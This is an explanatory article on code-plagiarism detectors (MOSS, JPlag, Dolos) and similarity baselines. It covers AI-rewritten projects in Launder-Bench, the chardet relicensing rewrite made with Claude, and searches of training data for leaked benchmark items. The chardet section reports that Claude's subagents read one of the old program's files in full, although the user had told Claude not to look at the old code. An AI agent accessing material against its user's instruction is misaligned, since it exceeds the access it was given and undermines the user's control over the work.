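An older method keeps every hash divisible by some number p, but offers no such guarantee. Schleimer and colleagues calculated that if it kept as many hashes as winnowing, it would have about a 13.5% chance of keeping none from the shortest passage that winnowing is guaranteed to catch. That figure assumes random hashes, but web pages are often repetitive. In their sample they found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no hash divisible by 50.

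The user's choice of k determines what counts as a match. If k is too small, ordinary idioms of the programming language match everywhere. If it is too large, a plagiarist can hide a copy by making small changes at short intervals. Schleimer and colleagues report a sharp threshold for each type of document, above which most matches result from copying and just below which obvious false alarms appear. They based this on looking through MOSS results, not on a formal experiment.

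To compare a whole class, MOSS builds an index of all selected hashes and their positions, looks up each program's fingerprint in the index, and ranks pairs of programs by the number of hashes they share. Schleimer and colleagues write that users have never reported a false positive, by which they mean a hash collision, where different passages happen to get the same hash. The passages MOSS reports do match, but a match does not establish that anyone copied them.

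### Greedy string tiling in JPlag

JPlag compares complete token sequences and not a selection of hashes. It uses greedy string tiling, an algorithm that Michael Wise developed in the 1990s. Wise, in *YAP3*, traces its development to the observation that students shuffle pieces of code whose order does not matter. The algorithm therefore looks for shared pieces regardless of where they stand:

1. Find the longest run of unmarked tokens that appears in both programs.
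2. Mark the tokens in that run, now called a tile, so that no later match can use them. If several runs are equally long, mark all that do not overlap.
3. Repeat until no shared run of at least M tokens remains. JPlag's default for Java in 2002 was M = 9.

The similarity of programs A and B is the share of their tokens that the tiles cover:

sim(A, B) = 2·coverage / (|A| + |B|)

Coverage is the total length of the tiles, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the programs. The square-root function has 11 tokens and the copy with the extra variable has 12. Their longest shared run is 10 tokens, from just before the loop to the end. The rest is too short to match, so the similarity is 2·10/(11 + 12), or 87%.

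The algorithm is called greedy because it always takes the longest run first. This does not always maximize coverage, but a search that guaranteed the maximum would take too long. In the worst case, even the greedy version takes time proportional to the cube of the programs' combined length. JPlag avoids most of that work by using hashes to find where matches might begin.

The formula gives a low score when someone copies a short program into a long one. If all 100 tokens of A reappear in B, a program of 900 tokens, the similarity is 2·100/1,000, or 20%. Containment, the fraction of A found in B, would be 100%. PyReprism's *Fingerprinting & similarity* documents both measures in a Python library based on winnowing. An instructor comparing solutions of similar length can use either, but someone looking for a short passage in a large body of text needs containment.

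### Syntax trees in Dolos

Dolos starts by parsing each program into a syntax tree, which records how its parts are nested. In the tree of the square-root function, the call to `sqrt` sits inside a declaration, inside the loop, inside the method. Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, explain that the tool then masks names, comments and the contents of text strings, writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens and applies winnowing to its k-grams. Finally, it looks for the longest runs of selected hashes that two programs share. The trees come from a general parser generator with parsers for more than 130 programming languages, and the remaining steps are the same for every language.

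Dolos also proposes a threshold above which a pair is suspicious. It assumes that each program's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the class falls into one of two bell curves, a lower one for honest work and one near 100% for plagiarism. The threshold is roughly where the curves cross. It therefore varies by exercise, which is useful because students who solve a tightly specified task will produce similar programs without copying. However, the method depends on the two groups being distinct, and honest solutions to a very short exercise may also score close to 100%.

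### Dependence graphs and code clones

A program dependence graph records which statements rely on others, either for a value or to determine whether they run. Swapping two unrelated statements changes the order of the code but not the graph. RUBY, one of the measures tested in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (Ebrahim and Joy, 2026), compares dependence graphs where it can build them, and otherwise compares syntax trees or plain tokens. Software engineers call similar fragments code clones and divide them into four types. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, while Type 2 clones may also have different names and literal values. In Type 3 clones, some statements are missing, new or altered. Type 4 clones do the same job with different code, like the two list-flattening functions in MBPP and in Olmo 3's training data. Token matching copes well with new layouts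 and names, and it can find partly edited code if the unchanged stretches are long enough, but it is unlikely to match the two flattening functions. *Language-Independent Clone Detection Applied to Plagiarism Detection* (Brixtel, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) notes that engineers mostly use clone detection to find duplicated fragments within large software systems. For that purpose, it matters little whether a programmer copied a fragment or wrote it twice.

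### Base code

Instructors often hand out part of a solution, such as a skeleton program with gaps to fill in. Every submission then contains that code, so without a filter every pair would look suspicious. MOSS lets the instructor submit this material as a base file. It fingerprints the base file the same way it fingerprints submissions, then discards every match with the base file.

Schleimer and colleagues describe material such as an instructor's skeleton program as "sanctioned copying", because students have permission to copy it. The nearest equivalent in court is the filter for public-domain material, which also removes text with a known source that both sides were free to use. But giving students permission to copy code doesn't end its legal protection. If a company sold the skeleton program as its own, the instructor could sue, and a court would have no reason to discard the disputed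 code just because students had been free to use it.

### Frequency filters

MOSS can also filter out shared code that nobody has identified in advance. It ignores any passage that appears in more than a set number of programs, which is ten by default but can be changed by the user. The MOSS developers explain in their submission script's notes that a passage found in many programs is probably legitimate sharing. For short introductory exercises, they recommend a maximum of three or four, which leaves only unusual matches but still catches groups of three or four plagiarists. PlagCheck, a tool for processing MOSS results, reproduces the accompanying guidance that the typical sign of plagiarism is a similar passage in two programs that does not also appear in very many others.

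CrystalBLEU, a measure designed for evaluating AI-generated code, works on the same principle. According to Ebrahim and Joy, it removes the most frequent n-grams in a collection before comparing two programs, because these tend to be common patterns or boilerplate. Sometimes such a filter is used for speed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a MOSS search that drops the most frequent hashes and looks up the rarest first, since rare hashes lead to fewer candidate documents.

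Counting how often a passage occurs gives an estimate of the denominator of the likelihood ratio, P(match | created independently). Suppose 60 of 100 students wrote a passage without copying. Finding it in two particular programs then multiplies the odds of copying by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If only three students in 100 would write it independently, the factor is about 33. MOSS ignores any passage that appears in more programs than a set limit, rather than weighting matches by how common they are. The default limit is a fixed number, so it is much stricter for a class of 500 than for a class of 20.

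The estimate also assumes that the students counted worked independently. Maertens and colleagues distinguish plagiarism between two students from "broadcast" events, in which a larger group shares a solution, for instance through social media. If 30 students in a class of 100 copy an unusual solution from a group chat, its passages appear in 30 programs, and MOSS with its default setting reports none of them. The plagiarism is harder to detect because more students copied. A court would keep these passages in the comparison because the task did not require the original author to write them that way.

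MOSS and a court can also disagree in the opposite case, when code is rare but dictated by outside requirements. Two students in the same class might both use an unusual sensor whose manual prescribes a fixed series of commands. The series appears in only two programs, so MOSS reports it if it is long enough. A court would exclude it as scènes à faire, because compatibility with the sensor left the students no choice. The judges in *Altai* disregarded the overlap between the two lists of services on similar grounds. A frequency filter could not have removed that overlap, because with only two programs to compare, every shared passage is equally common. Such a filter needs other programs written for the same task.

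*Add ability to ignore template code or frequently occuring fingerprints* (rien, 2024) introduced experimental options in Dolos to ignore base code and code found in more than a chosen number or percentage of files. The developer tried them on a recent plagiarism case. Without a filter, the confirmed copies had a similarity of 79%. Their scores fell as the filter became stricter, but they stayed at the top of the ranking even when Dolos ignored everything that appeared in more than a quarter of the files. A single case is limited evidence, and this one does not show what happens when half a class shares a solution.

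### Zeidman's procedure

Robert Zeidman, an engineer and consultant who wrote about classroom detectors in *Detecting Source-Code Plagiarism* (2004), is also known for a forensic procedure meant for legal disputes. An examiner first uses software to find the similar parts of two programs and then checks possible explanations for each similarity. Copying is the conclusion only if every innocent explanation fails. The grounds for filtering in *Altai* and *Gates Rubber* cover some of these explanations but not others:

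| Possible explanation | How it makes programs alike | Nearest ground for filtering in court |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party code | Both developers used the same library | Public-domain material, if anyone may use the library |
| Code-generation tools | The same tool wrote parts of both programs | No direct equivalent |
| Common names | Many programmers would call a counter `count` | Scènes à faire |
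| Common algorithms | Both developers followed a textbook method | Merger, or the filter for processes |
| Common author | One person wrote both programs and has fixed habits | No direct equivalent |

If copying is the only explanation left, the examiner still has to ask whether the copier had permission. The examiner studies the code before the comments, copyright notices or information about the companies involved, because a copier may have added false notices or names to hide the source.

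The table has gaps because Zeidman's procedure is mainly about copying in fact, while the court's filters are mainly about what copyright protects. A programmer's habits may explain why two programs look alike, and so count against copying, but they don't affect whether copyright protects the code. A public-domain routine that a court disregards can still help the examiner if some detail, such as a shared modification, shows which copy the defendant used.

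This procedure needs an examiner who can investigate each explanation but, unlike a frequency filter, does not need a large collection of comparable programs. If the list omits an explanation, such as coincidence or a shared manual, similarities with that cause will look like copying.

### Why the verdict is left to a person

*A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the MOSS home page, states that MOSS cannot determine why two programs are similar and that relying on its scores alone is a misuse. A person must read the matching passages, and the case for plagiarism should be as convincing as if that person had found them without MOSS. The guidance that PlagCheck reproduces gives two innocent explanations that a score cannot rule out, that both programs use the same public library or that both derive from the same third program. It advises instructors to start with the highest-ranked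 pair and work down until a large fraction of the matches are false alarms.

Experiments on JPlag show that the meaning of a similarity score depends on the exercise. Prechelt and colleagues tested it on several sets of student programs, after comparing all the programs by hand to establish which were plagiarised. In one set, students had written programs averaging 236 lines to compute the maximum flow through a network, and their solutions varied widely. With default settings, JPlag flagged both plagiarised pairs and no others. Another exercise, multiplying permutations, took an average of 43 lines and left little room for variation. Only 36% of the pairs JPlag flagged in that set were plagiarised, and it missed two of the six plagiarised pairs. Because the researchers used their own reading as the standard, these figures measure how well JPlag agrees with careful human judges and can't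 be used to estimate how often those judges were wrong.

Maertens and colleagues say the hardest part of dealing with plagiarism is gathering convincing evidence. Dolos therefore displays the two programs side by side and, if the instructor supplies submission times, shows how a solution may have spread through a class. Maisch and colleagues add an ethical reason for leaving the decision to a person, which is that an accusation can have serious consequences for a student.

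Even an exact match may be innocent. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (Folea and Slusanschi, 2026) recounts a story from Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture. Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix together, once failed to coordinate their work and each wrote the same 20-line assembly program. When Thompson compared the two versions, they matched character for character. He knew that neither of them had copied because he had written one of the programs himself, but a detector would have ranked the pair as most similar, and a frequency filter would not have changed that.

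## What similarity scores show when code has been rewritten

Thompson and Ritchie's programs matched exactly although neither man had copied. A program can also derive from another and barely resemble it. In *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) say that a good similarity measure needs credibility and resilience. Credibility means that independently developed programs get low scores, and resilience means that derived programs keep high scores after someone has modified them. Small generic files weaken credibility because they look alike in unrelated projects, while rewriting tests resilience.

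Resilience to rewriting used to matter less in practice. Maisch and colleagues note that detectors were adequate as long as disguising a copied program took a student more work than doing the assignment. With automatic tools, including language models, disguising the copy no longer takes more work.

### Tests on student and contest programs

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen copied pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two copied pairs score 60% and 30%, and three independent pairs score 40%, 20% and 10%. The copied pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC measures only ranking, so an examiner cannot use it to decide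 which score should count as suspicious.

Ebrahim and Joy calculated it for JPlag, Dolos and several other measures on two collections of Java programs. One has 911 pairs of programming-contest solutions, 251 of them plagiarised. The other has 460 pairs from introductory exercises, 365 of them plagiarised. Both collections sort the plagiarised pairs into six levels by how deeply the copier changed the code:

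| Level | Deepest change | JPlag AUROC | Dolos AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 2 | Names | 0.963 | 0.983 |
| 3 | Declarations | 0.887 | 0.938 |
| 4 | Functions | 0.739 | 0.842 |
| 5 | Control structures | 0.650 | 0.790 |
| 6 | Decision logic | 0.514 | 0.690 |

At level 6, JPlag was hardly better than guessing. CrystalBLEU, which ignores frequent n-grams, reached 0.767 at that level after the researchers removed comments and import statements. Even the JPlag figures may overstate its performance, because JPlag was used when the pairs in the contest collection were first labelled.

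The same experiment provides a rare measurement of how much filtering helps. Contestants often start from a personal template of standard code. The contest collection has one version with these templates and another from which its creators removed them by hand. JPlag's AUROC rose from 0.778 with the templates to 0.929 without them, and Dolos's rose from 0.840 to 0.916.

On the introductory exercises, JPlag reached only 0.557 and Dolos 0.717. A likely reason is that independently written solutions to such short exercises also resemble each other. Heavier editing cannot explain these results, because only half of the plagiarised pairs in that collection are at levels 4 to 6, compared with two thirds in the contest collection.

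Maisch and colleagues produced the derived programs themselves, so they did not have to rely on anyone's judgement about which pairs were plagiarised. They started with 1,037 student programs and generated 540 disguised versions or AI-written solutions. In one exercise, JPlag's median similarity score between a disguised program and its original was 18.2% after automatic refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, and 60.8% after rewriting by GPT-4.

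The researchers then added a step that converts equivalent constructions into one standard form before JPlag compares the programs. This restored a gap of 76 to 92 percentage points between the median scores of refactored copies and unrelated programs. That is close to a best case, because they used only kinds of refactoring that the new step could handle. The step made little difference to GPT-4's rewrites, some of which used a different algorithm. The GPT-4 results are also dated, and there was no guarantee that the rewritten programs still worked.

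### Launder-Bench and the independent baseline

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested rewrites of entire projects by a more recent model. It used 282 open-source projects, 199 mainly in Python and 83 in Java. A coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol described what each project did, then wrote a new version from the descriptions with the original code hidden. Some new versions kept the original language and others were in JavaScript. A rewrite qualified only if, when run, it exactly reproduced at least half of the original's recorded outputs, and 62% reproduced all of them.

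The benchmark tests detectors on these rewrites with two tasks. In 1,128 pairwise instances, a detector must decide whether a rewrite is paired with its source or with an unrelated repository. In 229 attribution instances, it must pick a rewrite's source from 20 candidates or abstain.

The researchers allowed abstention because a ranking always puts some candidate first, even if the true source is missing. To decide whether the top score means anything, they measured how similar each source is to other repositories in the same domain, usually five of them, that apparently share no history with it. The highest of these scores is the independent baseline:

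baseline(S) = max similarity(S, N), taken over the independent repositories N

Suppose the source is a program that reads spreadsheet files, and five other spreadsheet readers have similarity scores with it of 0.31, 0.35, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.52. A suspected rewrite's score then has to be above 0.52 to be evidence of copying. A score of 0.50 would not be enough, because one of the five programs scored 0.52 without copying.

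The baseline helps answer Judge Newman's question of whether programmers could write the code in many ways or only a few, because it will be high if there are only a few. It corrects the overall score for the similarity that is normal in the domain, whereas a frequency filter removes individual passages.

Hu and colleagues screened the independent repositories for copies but could not certify that the developers had worked independently. If any developer had copied from the source, the baseline would be too high and would hide derivation in other programs. Strict screening may instead set the baseline too low by excluding independently written programs that happen to be very similar.

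The next table gives results for every method that could process the whole benchmark except one based on summary statistics. Random guessing would rank the true source first 5% of the time.

| Method | AUROC | Source ranked first | Source ranked first and above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.661 | 22% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.591 | 9% | 2% |
| CodeBERT | 0.583 | 6% | 1% |
| Syntax-tree comparison | 0.558 | 5% | 1% |
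| Weighted token frequencies | 0.493 | 5% | 0% |
| Runs of five characters | 0.412 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Share of tokens in common | 0.288 | 0% | 0% |

The top three methods are neural networks that convert code into lists of numbers for comparison. UniXcoder ranked the true source first more than four times as often as guessing would, so some trace of the source survived. But in nearly all those cases, the rewrite was no closer to its source than an independent competitor. The bottom three methods have an AUROC below 0.5, which means derived pairs usually scored lower than unrelated ones.

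Translation into another programming language only partly explains the low scores. When both the source and the rewrite were in Java, UniXcoder's AUROC rose to 0.834, yet only 9% of rewrites exceeded the baseline. GraphCodeBERT accepted 50% of the Java rewrites, but also 24.3% of the unrelated pairs. In a smaller test on 40 Python projects, rewrites by two other language models also frequently fell below the baseline.

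Much of the surviving similarity came from the programs' required behaviour. In a comparison of token frequencies, a median of 53% of the overlap between source and rewrite came from words in the description of that behaviour. An independently written program with the same behaviour might well use those words too. A court would probably filter out many of them as dictated by compatibility, leaving even less to compare.

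Hu and colleagues tested SourcererCC, a token-based clone detector, but not JPlag or MOSS. SourcererCC had an AUROC of 0.501, about chance, on the limited set of pairs it could process. Ordinary token matching is therefore unlikely to have done much better, although this result is not a direct test of JPlag or MOSS.

The benchmark also uses a broad definition of derivation. It counts a rewrite as derived because the agent worked from a description of the source, even though the agent could not see the original code while writing. Altai's eight programmers worked in a similar way when they produced OSCAR 3.5, which the court found did not infringe. A low score on such a rewrite may therefore accurately measure how little of the original text or structure remains. It is misleading only if someone treats it as evidence that the rewrite has a separate origin.

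Although the files were hidden from the agent, the sources include Django, NumPy and other famous projects that were very probably in the model's training data. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the agent took from the descriptions and how much came from the model's training data.

### The chardet rewrite

A dispute in March 2026 raised the same questions about chardet, a widely used Python library that detects a text file's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006, after translating code from the Mozilla browser project. Its licence, the LGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to license it under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted a more permissive licence so that the library could become part of Python's standard distribution.

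On 2 March, Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, a complete rewrite, under the permissive MIT licence. He had made it in five days with Anthropic's Claude. *The Chardet Controversy* (Meeker) recounts that Pilgrim reappeared two days later to object. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes his argument that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard acknowledged his long exposure to the old code but replied that separating people from it is only a means of ensuring that the new code is independent. He thought he could show that independence directly by measuring similarity.

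#### What Claude had seen

Blanchard later published an account of the project based on his complete transcripts. He writes that Claude's training data included chardet. To test what Claude remembered, he asked it to describe the old program without looking anything up. Claude explained the general design in detail but got a formula and parts of the class structure wrong. It also supplied names for three internal states that the original code represents only as numbers. Claude evidently remembered a great deal about how chardet worked, but this test does not show whether it could have reproduced the code.

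Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code, but later made exceptions for files containing data he had compiled himself. Claude's subagents, helper processes it starts for particular tasks, also read one of the old program's main files in full, though he hadn't asked them to. The version history attributes 510 of that file's 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. Blanchard had committed the new detection code two days before the subagents read that file. The transcripts show no access to the files that did most of the old program's detection work.

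Access is therefore not in doubt, and Blanchard documents some reuse. Claude took mappings between languages and encodings, and tables of substitute characters, from the old files. Blanchard argues that the substitutions are facts set by encoding standards, and that he owns the copyright in his files anyway. If he is right, this reuse does not infringe, but it is still derivation. None of the matches that JPlag found between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 involves this material.

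#### What JPlag measured

Blanchard used JPlag to compare successive versions of chardet, and to compare the first version with the last. For each pair, JPlag reports an average, which uses the similarity formula given earlier, and a maximum, which is the containment of the shorter program in the longer one.

| Versions compared | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
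| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Version 6.0.0 was an ordinary update, and nobody disputes that it derives from 5.2.0. But its average similarity is only 3.30%, because Blanchard had added a large amount of code for training the program's language models. The maximum stayed at 80.05% because the detection code was still there.

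The size of version 6.0.0 also makes the 0.04% average in the next row much weaker evidence against copying than it seems. If version 7.0.0 had consisted entirely of code copied from 6.0.0, the maximum would have been 100%, but the average would have been only about 3% (0.04/1.30 × 100), because the programs' lengths fix the ratio between the average and the maximum.

The informative figure is the maximum, 1.30%, which is far below the maximum for any earlier update. It comes from three matches, totalling 47 tokens, which are not evidence of copying. One consists of import statements for different things, another sets up a command-line tool, and the third pairs a list of language codes with unrelated initial values.

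A second tool, Copydetect, compares individual files using winnowing. Its highest score was 59%, for a three-line file of a kind found in most Python packages. A match of about 10% between the two main detector files was more substantial. Both files count null bytes to recognise certain encodings and contain a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard attributes these overlaps to the task and to published standards, which is plausible, although he is not a neutral examiner.

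He also compared the new design with encoding detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM, and found that they all use similar general techniques. IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet, so their similarity partly reflects a common source. His score tables contain only versions of chardet, so they show how similar known derivatives are but provide no baseline from unrelated Python programs for the same task.

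Such a baseline would not have settled the matter, because the Launder-Bench rewrites usually scored no higher than their baselines even though they were derived from the originals. Corbet similarly argues that if a language model had translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be low, but most people would still consider the result derived from the original.

#### The licence question and what followed

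Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7.0.0 had to use that licence. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified copyrightable expression from earlier versions in the new one. He added that he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence himself.

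Pilgrim's objection and Fontana's answer concern different parts of a copyright case. Pilgrim's point about exposure to the old code bears on access and copying in fact, while Fontana was asking whether anything protected remained in the new code. Under *Altai*, Fontana could be right even if the new program is based in good part on the old one.

Later in March, Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which imposes even fewer conditions. The maintainers of Yocto, a project for building custom Linux systems, still rejected the upgrade to version 7.4.3 that Anavi (2026) proposed in *python3-chardet*. In the July discussion, they quoted a message from May, according to which Debian and Fedora were also avoiding the 7.x versions. Blanchard has kept releasing new versions, including 7.6.0 in August.

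The new chardet also had a contamination problem. According to its *Changelog*, some articles in its test files had also been used to train its statistical models. Version 7.4.0 used fingerprints of the test articles to exclude them from training. Accuracy still rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, but Blanchard improved the training and scoring methods in the same release, so the change does not show how much the overlap had inflated the earlier score.

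### What low and high scores can establish

A low score is good evidence against verbatim or lightly edited copying. At level 1 in Ebrahim and Joy's tests, JPlag scored a copied pair higher than an independent pair more than 99% of the time. If someone had pasted long stretches of the old chardet code into version 7.0.0, JPlag would almost certainly have found them.

When code has been thoroughly rewritten, a similarity score that fails to exceed the baseline is almost no evidence that the code is independent. With UniXcoder, 97.7% of the derived pairs in Launder-Bench failed to exceed the baseline, as did 99.6% of the unrelated pairs. A failure therefore multiplies the odds of derivation by 0.977/0.996, or about 0.98. Someone who thought derivation and independence equally likely before seeing the score should still think them about equally likely. A model may therefore have recalled a benchmark's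 solution even if its answer looks quite different.

A score above the baseline is more informative, but its strength as evidence depends on how many independent programs set the baseline. If there are five, a sixth independent program chosen in the same way has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the baseline, because each of the six is equally likely to be the most similar to the source. Even if every copy exceeds the baseline, a score above it can multiply the odds of copying by at most six. With 99 independent programs, the limit would be 100. The size of the margin and the particular passages that match may add further evidence.

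Hu and colleagues measured a much lower false-alarm rate for UniXcoder, 0.4%, but every unrelated pair in that calculation included a rewritten program, so the rate does not show how often ordinary independent code would exceed the baseline. When they removed the true source from the candidates in 20 attribution instances, UniXcoder still attributed the code to a wrong repository twice, and CodeBERT five times.

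Even a very high similarity score cannot rule out a common source or show which program came first, so an examiner also needs dates or version histories.

The independent programs used as a baseline must also come from a suitable population. Maisch and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to a student exercise from the assignment text alone. After the programs were converted to standard forms, GPT-4's solutions had a median similarity of about 25% to one another, roughly 17 percentage points higher than programs by different students. A baseline from the students' programs would therefore make many pairs of GPT-4 solutions look copied, even though the model wrote each one without being shown another.

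## Searching the training data for test items

An examiner comparing two similar programs usually has to infer what the second programmer had read. With an open model such as Olmo 3, anyone can search the training data for test items. The search still needs a measure of similarity. A strict measure misses reworded items, while a loose one flags text that would be in the data even if nobody had published the benchmark.

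### Matching runs of words

The oldest method is to search for n-grams (runs of n words) that a test item shares with the training data. In 2019, OpenAI used runs of eight words to estimate how much of several test sets was in GPT-2's training text. For GPT-3, a much larger successor, Brown, Mann and colleagues used runs of 13 words (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Before training, they searched the data for 13-grams from the test sets, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and removed each match with a window of 200 characters around it. A bug left some matches in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they compared its score on each full benchmark with its score on the items that had no match. The difference was small for most benchmarks.

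Under an exception described in the appendix on this procedure, the researchers ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents. They inspected these and found that most were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar material, which they wanted the model to learn.

This filter removes standard material, like the frequency filter in MOSS, and has the same default limit of ten. A stock legal phrase that appears in both a test item and a contract does not suggest that the item leaked. The researchers also considered this material legitimate for the model to learn, which resembles an instructor's reason for excluding a skeleton program.

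The rule also has the weakness of MOSS's filter. If people copy a test question to eleven web pages, its 13-grams match more than ten documents, and the search ignores them. Eleven appearances in a large web crawl are too few to show that a sentence is standard wording. The experiment by Bordt and colleagues showed that a model is most likely to remember these widely copied questions. Removing duplicate documents before the search reduces the problem, but it leaves pages that quote the same question within different text.

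Matching 13-grams also fails on short or reworded items. MBPP's description of the list-flattening exercise, "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", has ten words and therefore contains no 13-gram. In a longer item, changing every thirteenth word removes every match. For GPT-4, OpenAI matched characters instead of words. After removing spaces and symbols, it searched the training data for three random 50-character stretches from each test item. This can catch shorter items but still fails on reworded ones.

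### What developers' methods remove

Two documents from late 2025 describe more recent practice. They are Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published alongside the model, and the technical report on Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced both decontamination procedures, along with older ones, and applied them to duplicates of benchmark items that they had found in Olmo 3's training data:

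| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4, 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| UniXcoder similarity of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined figures include two other methods, one of which is a clone detector. UniXcoder was the best neural network at recognising rewritten projects in Launder-Bench, but here it found only one duplicate in 500.

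These percentages understate how well text matching works on raw data, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data and the remaining duplicates were mostly ones that such methods miss. But the table shows that a developer can follow standard practice and still train on many equivalents of test items. When a developer says it has decontaminated its data, readers can therefore rule out little beyond near-verbatim copies. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend filtering with a model trained to recognise semantic duplicates and reporting how many it finds.

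### Running a plagiarism detector on training data

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, directly used a plagiarism detector. They searched two public collections of training text, the Pile and the Stack, for the solutions to 500 MBPP tasks and to the 164 tasks in HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python functions. To limit computation, they searched only the Pile's GitHub code and 60 gigabytes of Python from the Stack.

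A training file may contain many functions, so a match with a short solution would be hard to detect by comparing whole files. The researchers moved a window of the solution's length through each file, one character at a time. At each position they computed the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and converted it into a similarity score from 0 to 100. They then ran Dolos, which compares syntax trees and ignores names, on only the 500 closest passages for each solution. Running it on everything would have been too slow, taking an estimated 520,000 processor hours for MBPP and the Stack's Python files alone.

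The final score for a benchmark solution p* and a training passage p is the higher of the two results:

S(p, p*) = max(S_surface(p, p*), S_semantic(p, p*))

Taking the maximum of the two scores catches copies that only one measure detects. For example, one file contained a copy of an MBPP solution with every line commented out. Dolos ignores comments, so it gave the copy a score of 0, but the edit-distance score was 91.

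Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen if some passage scored 100 on either measure:

| Benchmark | Solutions seen in the Pile | Solutions seen in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |

The Stack's figures are high even though it had already gone through decontamination by string matching for both benchmarks.

StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on the Stack, solved 41.6% of the MBPP tasks. It solved 71.2% of the 104 tasks whose solutions it had seen and 33.8% of the rest. In the mixture formula, f is 104/500, or 0.208. If the seen and unseen tasks are equally difficult, the score inflation is f·(p_m − p_g) = 0.208 × (71.2 − 33.8), or 7.8 points.

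Riddell and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at how CodeGen-NL did on the same tasks. That model was trained on the Pile, which contained matches for only two of the 104 solutions. Its largest version solved 19.6% of all MBPP tasks but only 11.5% of these 104. The 104 tasks were therefore not generally easier. If anything they were harder, in which case 7.8 points is an underestimate.

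The same check does not work for HumanEval. Of the 31 solutions seen in the Stack, 16 were also in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL had been exposed to about half of them too.

Even for MBPP, the control does not rule out another explanation. StarCoderBase was trained mainly on code, whereas the Pile is a general collection. A model trained on a lot of Python may be especially good at tasks whose solutions use common Python idioms, whether or not those solutions leaked. CodeGen-NL's low score shows that the tasks are not easy for every model, but they may still be easy for a model that is good at Python.

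The perfect matches make this explanation more plausible. One MBPP task asks for the closest smaller number than n, and its solution is `return (N - 1)`. Dolos matched it perfectly with a function called `parent`, which contains `return (i - 1)`. It also gave a score of 100 to the pair `return (n % 10)`, which finds a number's last digit, and `return (b << 1)`, which shifts a number's binary digits. Two programs this short have the same syntax tree once the detector ignores names and operators, so neither match is evidence that anyone published the MBPP solution.

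A solution may also be in the training data without the question it answers. StarCoderBase's training data contained at least ten perfect matches for the solution to the closest-smaller-number task, but the model still got the task wrong. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the solution is so simple that it may be hard for a model to associate it with any particular description.

Searching for only one solution per task can also produce an undercount, because it misses programs that solve the task differently. The researchers therefore describe their count as a minimum. But some of the perfect scores are chance matches, so the true count could be lower.

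These results are now mainly of historical interest, because StarCoderBase dates from 2023 and solved fewer than half of the MBPP tasks. A model that can solve nearly all such tasks unaided would gain little from the same leak.

### Judging tasks with a language model

Because a task can have many solutions, later methods compare the tasks themselves. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, the LLM Decontaminator. The researchers had trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items, and it reached scores comparable to GPT-4's, although n-gram matching did not detect the overlap. Their tool converts every item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the training items whose embeddings are closest to the test item's. It then uses a language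 model to check whether any of them is a rewording of the test item.

Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, replaced the yes-or-no question with four categories, inspired by the types of code clone. Their examples and the number of labelled pairs in each category are as follows:

| Category | Relation between the tasks | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | The solutions are interchangeable | Both ask for the largest number in a list | 29 |
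| Nearly identical | One is a minor variant of the other | One also asks for the largest number's position | 108 |
| Shared logic | Different aims, same method | Both ask for the longest string, but one specifies how to break ties | 128 |
| Unrelated | No meaningful overlap | Reversing a string and finding the shortest path through a network | 275 |

The boundary between the middle two categories is unclear. The example of "shared logic" would fit the definition of "nearly identical" equally well, since the tasks differ only in the rule for ties.

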